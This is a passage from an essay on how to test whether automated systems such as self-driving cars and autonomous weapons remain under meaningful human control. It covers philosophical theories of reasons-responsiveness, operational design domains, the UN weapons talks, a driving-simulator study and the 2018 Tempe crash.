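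This may be true of people, but it is easy to design a machine for which it is false. Car C's makers might have programmed it to brake only for obstacles more than two metres wide, to avoid false alarms. Its detection and brakes both work, but its success with the lorry shows nothing about what it would do for a child. The reason for leniency doesn't apply to machines either. A low standard for reactions keeps weak-willed people, such as the basketball fan, responsible for what they do. The test of car C is meant to establish whether people control it, not whether it is responsible, and a car that detects a child and drives on is not under their control in the way that matters. A tester therefore needs a range of scenarios for reactions as well as for recognition.

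Some philosophers think one reaction is too few even for people. Michael McKenna proposes requiring more than one, but fewer than the number of scenarios in which the person recognises reasons. He concedes, following a remark by Alfred Mele, that it is hard to say how many fewer.

### Why one distant success proves little

Car D brakes for a lorry lying across both lanes. A tester can infer from this that the car is able to brake, but not that it would brake for a person, who is smaller, moves differently and reflects less radar. Cyr and Tognazzini describe a golfer who hits the ball into a bunker. A hole-in-one was a real possibility, but the golfer doesn't have the ability to hit one. They use the example to answer Christopher Franklin, who argued that Fischer and Ravizza's theory implicitly requires an ability to do otherwise. The example also counts against relying on a single scenario.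 If a possible hole-in-one doesn't show that a golfer has an ability, one possible reaction doesn't obviously show that a mechanism has a capacity.

Requiring more successes is the natural remedy, but McKenna, following a point of Fischer and Ravizza's, shows why it isn't enough. Edwina would have refused to help Edward, who has no toes, only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song or had smelled of garlic. She acts differently in three kinds of scenario, and one could add many more with other caps and songs. But each new scenario only adds to the evidence that Edwina has no idea what counts as a reason for helping somebody.

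A car can be like Edwina. Suppose it brakes for a pedestrian carrying an umbrella, standing on a manhole cover, or walking past a red door. A tester could run ten thousand scenarios with different umbrellas and doors and record ten thousand successes. The scenarios have to vary both the things that matter to the decision, such as the person's position and speed, and the things that shouldn't, such as the umbrella, so that the tester can see whether the car's behaviour depends on the right ones.

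Fischer and Ravizza's safeguard is an imaginary interviewer, a sane and reasonable third party who asks the agent about various reasons and checks that the answers form a pattern in touch with reality. By asking about a few prices, the interviewer would catch the concert-goer who would refuse to pay $5 million but would pay $6 million. The same method works on a braking system whenever the scenarios have a natural order. If the system brakes for a pedestrian walking at one speed and for another walking a little faster, it should also brake for one walking at a speed in between.

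However, a pattern can be easy to understand and still be wrong. A car that brakes only for people in yellow jackets follows an intelligible pattern, as does a classifier that relies on snow. The interviewer is also supposed to understand the agent's values and beliefs, and it is doubtful that a braking system has either. For a machine, then, the interviewer has to compare the pattern with the reasons of the people the machine is meant to serve.

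### Coates and Swenson's measure of control

Coates and Swenson say that a person has more control when the nearest scenario in which they respond rightly is more similar to the actual one. They don't set a limit beyond which scenarios no longer count. Their example is two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia was depressed and couldn't get herself off the couch. Thomas was watching one of his favourite films and didn't feel like going. Both knew they ought to go. Both would have left the house to escape a fire or to collect $1,000,000, so both are at least weakly reactive.

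Thomas and Marcia differ in how much would have had to change before they went. For Thomas, a duller evening on television or a slightly less lazy mood would have been enough. Marcia would have stayed on the couch despite such small changes, and only something like the fire or the money would have moved her. Coates and Swenson conclude that Thomas had more control over what he did and deserves more blame. They also use this distance to explain in what sense keeping the promise was harder for Marcia.

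In the street case, the proposal distinguishes between cars that a pass-or-fail test would treat alike. Suppose that three cars each hit the woman. One would have stopped if her coat had been a little lighter, another only if she had been wearing a reflective vest, and the third only if a lorry had been in her place. The first car was closest to responding correctly, and it seems right to say that its makers and users came closest to having control over it. An investigator could measure how close the car was by lightening the coat step by step until it braked.

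But the nearest success can be misleading when a system is erratic. Suppose a car decides whether to brake partly by the last digit of its clock. Whenever it hits somebody, it would have stopped in an almost identical scenario where the clock was a fraction of a second further on. If we measured control only by the distance to the nearest success, the car would have a great deal of it. Coates and Swenson could answer that the car in that scenario isn't reacting to a reason, since the time on its clock is no reason to brake, and that it must meet Fischer and Ravizza's minimum conditions before we can ask how much control it has. That answer is convincing for the clock but harder to apply to trained software, where a tester may see that a slight change in the picture led to braking without knowing whether the software had responded to the woman or to something irrelevant. Testing many nearby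 scenarios and counting how many go right is a better guide than finding the nearest one that does.

Coates and Swenson think an agent's degree of responsibility depends on more than how close the scenarios are to the actual case. In their example, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a shop. Either would have refrained if they had noticed the security cameras, and it would have taken very little for them to notice, so they are equally reactive. Alexandra is still less responsible, because a normal teenager recognises fewer moral reasons and applies them less consistently. Likewise, a braking system can need only a small change in circumstances to respond correctly in a particular case and still recognise too few kinds of hazard.

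### What makes one scenario closer than another?

All these uses of closeness depend on a way of ranking scenarios by similarity, and counting differences doesn't work. Coates and Swenson, who borrow heavily from Lewis here, begin with a world that differs from ours only by one more blade of grass on somebody's lawn, which is about as close as a world can be. Then they consider Dan, who climbs El Capitan without falling. In one alternative he slips and falls to his death. In another he slips, gravity fails briefly in that spot, and he floats to the top. The second alternative may share more facts with the actual world, since Dan ends up alive at the summit, but the fatal fall is closer because it keeps the law of gravity. They conclude that people have to judge similarity as a whole, and that what counts as a minor difference depends on the context.

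For questions of responsibility, Coates and Swenson also restrict the comparison to the chains of causes leading to the action. They ignore anything causally isolated from it, much as Fischer leaves the Devil out of Jones's case. On this view, the light that reaches a car's camera may greatly affect how close two driving scenarios are, but the paint on a house in the next street does not.

An engineer could still mean at least three things by "close". One is physical likeness, or how little the street would have to change. Another is likelihood, or how easily the scenario could have come about. The third is likeness in the machine's inputs. Suppose the street is next to a school at the end of the day and the sky is partly cloudy. The table ranks three scenarios by each measure, with 1 as the closest.

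| Scenario | Physical likeness | Likelihood | Likeness of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman steps out in the same light | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A child runs out from the school gate | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The woman steps out as the sun shines into the camera | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The woman has to move only a metre or so, but she is an adult who has seen the car, so she is less likely to step in front of it than a child is to run out of a school. The sunny scenario requires only that a cloud move, which this ranking counts as a smaller change to the street than adding a child. It is the least likely scenario because two things have to happen at once, and its inputs differ most from the actual case because the sun changes nearly every pixel. In a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with a 60-degree field of view, a woman 30 metres away takes up about 94 by 28 pixels, or 0.13% of the picture. If she steps into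 the road, hardly anything changes except that patch and the one she leaves behind. A tester with time for only one scenario would choose the woman if closeness is measured by physical change or by inputs, and the child if it is measured by likelihood. That choice determines the verdict if the car brakes for adults but fails to detect children.

Comparing pixels is also only one way to measure inputs, and it can be a poor guide to how the software processes them. Image classifiers sometimes change their answers after alterations that a person can't see. A new background affected the husky classifier more than a new animal did. In the *CARE-Drive* experiment, limiting the length of the explanation changed the model's decisions although nothing on the road was different.

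A test of control should measure how close two scenarios are independently of how similarly the software processes them. Suppose a faint reflection on the lens makes a car fail to detect a pedestrian. If closeness depended on the software's processing, this scenario would count as distant because the reflection changes that processing so much, and a test limited to close scenarios would leave it out. The more easily irrelevant details disrupt a system, the more of its failures such a test would leave out.

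The philosopher Alan Hájek objects to ranking possible worlds by similarity, and also to considering only the top-ranked worlds, however they are ranked. If the closest scenario is one in which the woman steps into the street now, a scenario in which she steps out half a second later is slightly less similar but just as important to her. A tester can address this second objection by running many close scenarios instead of only the closest, but the first objection remains because someone still has to decide what makes a scenario close.

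### Closest available, or close enough?

A tester could also use closeness as a rule in two easily confused ways. The first is to look for the closest scenario with a sufficient reason to brake, however far away it is. The second is to include every scenario within a certain distance and ignore the rest.

A tester could be required to use the closest scenario of the relevant kind, or allowed to ignore any scenario beyond a certain distance. These rules give different results in a story about a concert hall, which Whiteley retells and Fischer credits to Nozick. A man has been to concerts in a certain building and rightly believes that it is a concert hall. If it weren't a concert hall, it would house a secret nuclear reactor. The government would have told everyone that it was a concert hall, and anyone who came to buy a ticket would have turned back, drowsy and sick, so the man would still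 have believed it was one. Fischer thinks the man nevertheless knows that it is a concert hall, because the reactor scenario is remote. But in the story, that is also the closest scenario in which the building isn't a concert hall, so the man fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

The same ambiguity affects vehicles that run in separate lanes behind a barrier. The closest scenario with a pedestrian in the lane might be one in which somebody climbs over the barrier. A vehicle that can't handle pedestrians fails if the test must include the closest scenario, but it may pass if the test includes only what could easily have happened, since that might exclude the climber. Nozick's conditionals support the stricter test if they are read as covering only the closest worlds. A tester who wants the more lenient test has to say how distant a scenario can be before it is excluded,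 and similarity alone doesn't set that limit.

Closeness is most useful when the question is about one past action. If a car has hit the woman, investigators want to know whether it would have stopped had she worn a lighter coat, had the car been going at 30 km/h, or had the driver been watching the road. Each of these scenarios changes one thing about the actual event and helps to show whose decision made the difference. Knowing whether the same car would have coped with a snowstorm does little to explain why it failed on a dry street. Investigators can compare each scenario with what actually happened, and they can try several measures of similarity to see whether the verdict changes.

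An official deciding whether to allow 100,000 cars onto the road for ten years has no single actual case from which to measure closeness. Each trip has its own nearby scenarios, and a scenario that is remote from one trip will be close to another. A child running into the road is unlikely on a motorway and quite likely outside a school. Starting from a single ordinary afternoon would make the range of scenarios far too narrow. The official could instead start from every trip the cars might make, but most of the work would then be deciding which trips those are, and closeness doesn't help with that.

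### Can a test stay in the actual world?

These difficulties are a reason to consider a test that doesn't rely on other possible worlds. One critic of Fischer and Ravizza proposes replacing their test with one in which a tester observes a mechanism in the actual world over a period and checks whether it responds to reasons often enough. Fischer and Ravizza's test instead considers how the mechanism would behave at one moment in many possible worlds. The critic argues that moderate responsiveness, as they define it, can't justify blame or retributive punishment.

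The proposal to judge a system by its actual record suits machines such as cars, which can keep records. If 300 people have stepped in front of a car, it may have braked every time. A car that failed at random in 1% of such cases would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of a perfect record, or about 5%, so the record would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1% for encounters like those 300. It would be no evidence about how the car responds to people in dark coats at dusk if none of the 300 encounters was of that kind. Waiting longer fills such gaps only if new kinds of encounter turn up, and a software update may replace the mechanism in the meantime. Somebody also has to choose the period and the roads, which is much like choosing a range of scenarios. Records are a good check on a test, but a tester who wants to find a rare danger before it hurts anyone will have to use scenarios that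 are not in them.

A more fundamental objection is that what happens in other possible worlds has no bearing on control. In *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention* (2012), Fischer calls his theory an "actual-sequence" model, on which responsibility doesn't require access to alternative possibilities. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio thinks this is hard to reconcile with a test based on what would have happened. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) presents her argument through two gunmen. Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but would not have done so if he had learned that Furt had five children who depended on him. Insensitive Frank shoots his own enemy for similar reasons, but learning that his enemy had five dependent children would not have stopped him. Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that only Frank acts freely. Yet the two shootings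 seem to have the same causes, and if only the actual causes matter, it is unclear how one man can be free and the other not.

Sartorio looks for a difference in the actual causes. She counts absences as causes, so Frank shoots partly because there are no dependent children, while their absence plays no part in what Insensitive Frank does. Similarly, a working car drives on partly because nobody is in the road. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* objects that this would produce far too many causes. Staying at home for the weekend would be caused by the absence of interesting films and also by the absence of violent intruders, and there seems to be no good way to count the first as a cause but not the second. A tester would also have to know whether the car would have braked for people to find out whether their absence was a cause of its driving on, which brings back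 the scenarios that Sartorio's account was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* offers another answer, based on Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. If Frank is responsive to reasons, he would have given up the belief that led him to shoot when faced with good evidence against it, whereas Insensitive Frank's belief was fixed. The states that actually caused the two shootings therefore differed, even though no evidence came up that would have revealed the difference.

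This answer works well for cars. Two cars drive past an empty kerb, one with a working detector that finds nobody, the other with a jammed detector that always reads "clear". The jammed part is in the second car throughout the trip, and a mechanic could find it without imagining any other world. Asking what the car would do if somebody stepped out is another way to find the same fault, and often the only practical one with trained software, where the equivalent of the jammed part may be spread over millions of numbers. The scenarios are then evidence about the actual machine. Cyr and Tognazzini make room for a similar position when they point out that responsibility could require certain facts about other worlds without those facts being what makes a person responsible.

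Cyr and Tognazzini answer an objection by Yishai Cohen, in which Zoe travels back 20 years and tries to kill her younger self, who stops her. There is no scenario in which young Zoe lets her older self succeed, since the older Zoe would then never have existed. So young Zoe seems unable to respond to any reason for giving in. If the attacker were an unrelated traveller called Amy, there would be such scenarios, although young Zoe herself would be no different. Cyr and Tognazzini reply that the mechanism is what matters, so a scenario with another attacker will do. Young Zoe might, for example, let an enemy soldier kill her to save her community. Similarly, when a barrier or a locked gate makes the exact scenario impossible, a tester can find out whether a vehicle's brakes respond to pedestrians by putting a dummy in front of it somewhere else.

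Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, rejects the idea that responding to a reason consists in tracking it across possible worlds. On his view, an action responds to a reason if the reason explains the action in the right way, so that it is no accident that the two go together. A car can therefore brake because the woman has stepped out, even if it would have failed to detect her in a slightly different coat. This seems right for one successful stop, but it gives little assurance to anyone who has to rely on the car tomorrow. Even for the one stop, an engineer who wants to know whether the woman explains the braking will probably run the scene again without her.

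The last objection concerns failures that no choice of scenarios would remove. In *The Fallibility Paradox* (2019), Sripada imagines Fei, who does a fairly demanding psychological task over a long series of trials. She is deeply committed to doing her best, and the processes behind her actions are extremely reliable, so she counts as responsive to reasons on every trial. But she is human and will inevitably make a few mistakes. Since she meets the standard on those trials too, theories of this kind imply that she had control over the mistakes, which seems wrong. Sripada calls such theories overinclusive, meaning that they count people as responsible for too much.

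Fischer has suggested that agents with extremely weak wills may be responsible without being blameworthy. This fits Fei rather better than the reply a defender could give, which Sripada also considers, that a different mechanism was at work when Fei slipped. That reply is risky because if a separate, unresponsive mechanism caused every error, nobody would ever be responsible for one, and a carmaker could disown every crash in the same way.

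With machines, the paradox is less troubling if one asks about the people who decided to use them. Suppose a braking system fails at random in one of every 10,000 encounters. A million encounters should produce about 100 failures, but a tester who recreates any one of them will almost always see the car brake correctly. Nearby scenarios would reveal no fault in the mechanism, and it would be odd to say that an engineer controlled when a particular failure occurred. But the company can know the failure rate before it sells the car, and it can decide whether to accept 100 failures or pay for a second sensor.

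## Should the test stop at the conditions the system was designed for?

An official who has to approve 100,000 cars can ask the maker in what conditions it expects them to work, and test them there. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) follows it in defining an ODD as the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives makers a common way to write down an ODD. It sorts the conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

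*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) uses a finer, six-layer scheme from the PEGASUS method. The table uses this scheme to describe an imaginary shuttle bus in a small town.

| Layer | The shuttle's ODD |
|---|---|
| Road | Two-lane streets with clear lane markings |
| Traffic infrastructure | Ordinary signs and traffic lights, speed limit of 50 km/h |
| Temporary changes | No roadworks or accident sites |
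| Moving objects | Cars, cyclists, and pedestrians at marked crossings |
| Environment | Daylight, dry or light rain |
| Digital infrastructure | A mobile signal good enough for a remote operator |

A test that stops at the ODD includes every scenario that fits all six rows, and no others. For example, it includes a cyclist who swerves on a dry afternoon but not snow at midnight. This limit is easier to apply than closeness because nobody has to rank scenarios by similarity. It also suits a decision about a whole fleet.

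A tester can use the ODD to decide which scenarios to ignore, but still has to choose among the rest. Zhang and colleagues count every combination of the relevant factors as part of an ODD, and they describe the number of possible driving scenarios as virtually infinite. Even ten factors with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations, which would take more than 18 years to run at one a minute.

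### The case for stopping there

The shuttle's maker has made no promises about snow. A lift that safely carries eight people isn't defective because its cable would snap with eighty, and its installers have it under control as long as they can prevent overloading. Zhang and colleagues report that makers of highly automated vehicles usually handle the endless variety of traffic in this way, by limiting the operational design domain (ODD).

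The theory of meaningful human control gives some support to limiting the test to design conditions, because it applies the test to the human-machine system and not the software alone. Suppose the shuttle's software can't cope with snow, but the operating company keeps the vehicle in the depot whenever snow is forecast. The company has recognised a reason and acted on it. Testing the software in a snowstorm would reveal a weakness that the larger system already handles.

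If snow starts during a trip, a fallback takes over. Hans and Walter describe two for a vehicle that can no longer meet the requirements of its ODD. A human safety driver can take the wheel, or the vehicle can carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which often means slowing to a safe stop. On this view, what happens outside the ODD is a matter for the driver's training or the design of the safe stop, and the automated driving has no further role.

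Makers and authorities can also change the surroundings so that difficult situations don't arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a car that can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians but has its own lanes. More generally, they want people to design for control at the level of the machine, its environment, and the social and institutional practices around it. A weakness at one level can be acceptable if another level makes up for it. For the shuttle, a town might fence a road, add crossings where people already cross, or close a street to other traffic during operating hours.

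Each of these changes adds something to the system that can fail. Somebody has to repair the fence and put out the barriers for a closed street each morning. A tester who relies on the fence therefore has to ask what would happen if it had a hole in it. Changing the surroundings is still often the better solution, because it is much easier to check a fence than to check how trained software will react to every kind of pedestrian.

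### Weapons launched only where they should work

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, makes a similar argument about weapons. The law of armed conflict requires attacks to have lawful effects, but it doesn't matter whether the weapon's own abilities or the way people use it ensure this. A weapon therefore only has to suit the situation in which the commander means to use it, and "does not have to be perfect". For this reason, Roorda thinks critics of autonomous weapons ask the wrong question when they ask, as they often do, whether a machine could ever tell soldiers from civilians or weigh harm to civilians against military advantage.

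He illustrates this with NATO's procedure for choosing and attacking targets. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets and a commander sets goals. The staff then select and check particular targets, compare the available weapons, assign one, plan the mission, and assess the result. After a certain moment in this process, nobody can influence the violence any more. For a sniper, that moment is when the trigger is pulled. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires when it identifies one, it is when the platform is launched, even if the first shot comes much later.

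Whoever makes that decision has to judge whether the effects will be acceptable. According to Roorda, this depends on knowing the present situation, how the weapon is likely to function, how the situation may change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. A commander who isn't sure can narrow the mission, in effect drawing up an ODD for that mission alone. Roorda lists many ways to narrow it, including attacking only types of target that don't resemble anything civilian nearby, shrinking the area, shortening the time between launch and effect, and staying away from cluttered places.

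Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control an outcome without being near it in space or time, and that rules and procedures help create control. But they disagree that existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon. A procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon's limits, but an overworked commander may still not understand them. They also cite concerns that people who depend on computers for decisions may come to feel less responsible for the results. If commanders lack the training to understand the weapon or don't see its actions as their own, the tracing condition fails even if everyone followed the procedure.

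Roorda partly anticipates this. He writes in a footnote that commanders and their staff should know, to a reasonable standard, how a weapon would respond to potential situations, and that this may be harder when the weapon runs on millions of lines of code. He sees a paradox in that commanders may restrict a weapon's use more the more sophisticated it is, because they don't understand what it would do. The two sides therefore agree that the commander has to know where the weapon's domain ends, but disagree about whether present procedures ensure this. A tester could investigate by giving commanders a weapon's documentation and asking them to predict what it would do in various situations. Testing the weapon only inside its domain would not show whether commanders know where that domain ends.

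Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) have another objection to control at the planning stage, which they call the Dutch approach. They consider it too permissive. It gives little help with targets of opportunity, which turn up during an operation, and it is especially troubling when the weapon operates among civilians with no human restraint after launch. They are equally critical of proposals to impose a single strict form of human control on every weapon and every use.

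Roorda's restrictions on time and area partly address this. People on foot cover about 5 km in an hour, so a commander who has checked everything within 5 km of the target area can more or less rule out new arrivals on foot for the next hour. People in cars could still arrive within minutes. If the weapon is to search for six hours, the commander learns very little from the check about the last five. A tester who stops at the planned conditions would assume that the area stays empty, which the commander doesn't know.

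### Limits on weapons in the UN talks

Several of Roorda's restrictions also appear in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft by the group of governmental experts that prepares the UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under this draft, the people responsible for using a weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. Ways to do this include limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks it can carry out autonomously. The draft would also prevent a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. Without that rule, a weapon could change the limits its commander had set.

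In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was meant as a step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to a UN transcript, Turkey would join the consensus on the experts' report only if it was understood that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations.

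The convention's review conference then ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Under the convention, a single country can block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people.

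At the end of 2026, no treaty devoted to autonomous weapons restricts where, for how long or against what a commander may use one. General humanitarian law still applies. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. Roorda's argument depends on limits that make this ignorance harmless, and for now it is largely up to each country to set them.

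### Who draws the boundary?

If the test stops at the operational design domain (ODD), the developer decides what gets tested and has an incentive to leave out hard situations. Even an honest developer can leave them out, because engineers naturally describe the conditions they thought about, and these are also the conditions they built the system for.

Suppose that in one year 1,000 people step in front of the imaginary shuttle, 900 of them at marked crossings and 100 elsewhere. It stops for 899 of the people at crossings and 40 of the others. If the ODD includes all pedestrians, the shuttle stops in 93.9% of cases, which no town would accept. If it includes only pedestrians at crossings, as in the table above, the figure is 99.9%. The maker can get the higher figure by adding "at marked crossings" to the ODD, without making the shuttle any safer for the 60 people it didn't stop for elsewhere.

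A narrow ODD is misleading unless the operator can keep the vehicle inside it. The shuttle's operator can enforce "daylight" by running it only during daylight hours, but nobody can enforce "pedestrians at marked crossings" on an ordinary street, because that depends on how other people behave. A tester could therefore ask who ensures that each condition in an ODD holds, and how. If there is no good answer, the test should still include scenarios in which the condition doesn't hold.

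Zhang and colleagues propose that the ODD should cover all the behaviour by other road users that a vehicle ought to tolerate. A vehicle that can't safely handle a tolerable mistake by another road user has a functional insufficiency, meaning its specification or performance isn't good enough. If the other person's behaviour goes beyond the ODD and causes danger, they call the event a hazardous ODD exit. They admit that they know of no method for defining an ODD completely, so the boundary between these two cases may be vague. The person who steps out between crossings could be classed as either, and that choice determines whether the fault lies with the vehicle.

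Regulators can offset some of the developer's influence. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted what UN News calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The approach relies heavily on the manufacturer, which needs a safety management system and has to present a safety case, a documented argument that its vehicles are safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, gives the new regulation's number as 185 and lists the fallback requirements among the parts that negotiators were still amending before the final version.

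The proposal for a parallel Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines virtual, track and real-road tests with monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are in use. The monitoring matters most here, because pedestrians between crossings will appear in reports from the road even if a manufacturer leaves them out of its simulations, although some of them may have been hurt by then.

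### What a system can do and what it ought to do

Another remedy is to define the ODD in moral as well as technical terms. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose a moral operational design domain, which covers where a system ought to operate as well as where it can. They give the example of a hammer, which works as a weapon but ought to be used for nails. This is obvious, and unless the hammer is faulty, the user is clearly responsible for using it properly. The acceptable uses of an automated vehicle or a program that selects job applicants are much less obvious, so somebody has to work them out and write them down.

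To define the conditions a system is designed for, designers first describe the setting, with its objects, people and relationships. They then look for the moral reasons that matter in it by studying earlier cases and by interviewing or holding workshops with the people affected. For an automated vehicle, the reasons might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. These can conflict, and different groups will rank them differently. The designers also have to keep the system within the conditions they have defined. Geofencing, which stops a vehicle from leaving a mapped area, can enforce a geographical limit. Aircraft already have flight envelope protection, which prevents a pilot from giving commands that would take the plane outside its safe limits.

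In the hammer example, morality makes the domain smaller by ruling out a use that is technically possible. In the shuttle's case, moral considerations can also show that the technical domain is too small. A vehicle on a town street ought to stop for people who cross between the crossings, whether or not it can. If it can't, the maker can either improve the shuttle or keep it off that street. A purely technical ODD would hide this gap between what the shuttle ought to do and what it can do, because it would record only the latter. The main advantage of the moral ODD for testing is that the range of scenarios depends on what people are entitled to expect from the vehicle, so the maker can't shrink that range by building a worse one.

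Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the moral ODD won't have a sharp boundary, because people disagree about morality and much of it is hard to measure. They want people to be able to decide against using an AI at all in some settings, and they conclude that humans, not the AI, should decide if and when the system may leave its moral domain. A remote operator might, for instance, let the shuttle mount an empty pavement to make way for an ambulance. The designers are unlikely to have anticipated that case, and a test that counted every departure from the domain as a failure would penalise a good decision.

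A system can also be under human control and still behave badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, to gain an advantage. They argue that this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants, for the commander's bad reasons, and the commander is plainly to blame. The moral ODD is a good guide to which scenarios a test should include, but a system outside it may still be under somebody's control.

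### Handing over at the boundary

The case for stopping at the ODD depends on a person or a safe stop taking over beyond it, and the human-machine system can handle that transition well or badly. Somebody or something has to notice that the conditions have changed and alert whoever is to take over early enough. Scenarios that stay inside the ODD don't test this, and neither do scenarios that begin with the driver already holding the wheel in the snow.

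Boundaries can also move. Hans and Walter consider a truck that drives itself between depots, mostly on motorways. Roadworks may replace the lane markings and put up signs that overrule the usual ones, so a stretch of road that was inside the domain in the morning may be outside it by the afternoon. The truck can stop and wait for help, which may disrupt other traffic, or ask a remote driver to take over while it is still moving. Hans and Walter favour remote driving for such dynamic situations, and Hans works for a company that provides it. But remote driving needs a stable network connection, and they acknowledge that patchy coverage can split a remote driver's domain into disconnected areas. A truck that met roadworks between two of these areas would be outside both its own domain and the remote driver's.

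Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a principle from earlier work on human-machine systems that is useful for handovers: nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver who may take the wheel at any time has full authority, but has hardly any ability if the car warns them only at the last second. Blaming the driver for a resulting crash would give them more responsibility than they could act on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise want psychological evidence that drivers are able and motivated to do their part when needed.

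*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, May 2026) reports some evidence of this kind from a driving simulator. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual reality headset and drove along a two-lane rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering. They had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. After one manual trial, each person completed eight trials with automated steering. In all eight, the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning, so the driver had to notice and intervene.

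The study compared two ways for a driver and an automated system to share steering. With haptic shared control, both steered continuously, and each could sense the other's force. With traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to switch it off, and it gradually took over again after the driver let go. The table shows how traded control differed from shared control, in standard deviations of each measure.

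| Measure | Traded compared with shared control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 longer |
| Driver's greatest steering force | 0.57 higher |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | 0.35 lower |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 lower |

Drivers who shared the wheel reacted sooner and kept a larger margin before a collision. Some of the difference in reaction times and takeovers may come from the measurements, because George and colleagues had to define a driver's response differently for the two modes. The difference in margin doesn't have this problem, but it is smaller and the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.03).

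After each automated trial, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how far they felt in control, responsible, understood by the vehicle and so on. George and colleagues had made 15 predictions about how these ratings would relate to behaviour, and the data confirmed only one, which was that drivers felt less understood by the vehicle the more they and the automation pushed against each other. The vehicle was following a recorded path and did not understand them at all. Contrary to another prediction, drivers reported more control in trials where they reacted later to the failure. The team tentatively suggests that an early reaction needs only a small correction, while a late one needs a large movement that feels more like being in charge. None of the predicted links between behaviour and the feeling of responsibility appeared.

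The evidence is fairly strong for the confirmed prediction (p = 0.001) and weaker for the surprising result about late reactions (p = 0.014). George and colleagues present the study as preliminary because its participants were few and similar. Even so, it is a reason not to substitute drivers' impressions for testing, since a driver who feels in control after a late, dramatic swerve may have had less of the control that matters to the motorcyclist.

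George and colleagues gave both modes the same moral ODD so that they could compare only the ways of sharing control. A test based only on where the automation is supposed to work would therefore find no difference between the modes. Yet they differed in how quickly a human corrected the same mistake, and overtaking a motorcycle on a dry country road was well within the system's intended task. The need for a handover can therefore arise well inside the ODD as well as at its edge.

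These drivers were probably much readier to intervene than most. The experimenters had told them that the system might cause collisions and they would need to step in. Each trial lasted under two minutes, and every automated trial contained a failure. Someone who has watched a car drive itself correctly for weeks has much less reason to expect one.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. But its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing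 the road outside a crossing, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unidentified object. Each time the classification changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path.

The Board concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was looking at her phone when she was supposed to be watching the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

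A tester who stops at the ODD could pass or fail the software, depending on how they read the ODD. If it is a list of roads, speeds, weather and light, the crash happened inside it, since the car was on one of Uber's chosen test routes on a clear night. A person walking across the road then belongs in the test, and the software fails. But J3016 defines the ODD by what the makers designed the system for, and they hadn't designed it for somebody crossing there. On that reading, Herzberg's crossing was outside the ODD, so the tester leaves it out and the software may pass. The software would then escape being tested on the same omission that made the car dangerous, which is a strong reason to reject the second reading. It is also a strong reason to insist that developers write down the ODD, including what other people can be expected to do on those roads, before anyone tests the system.

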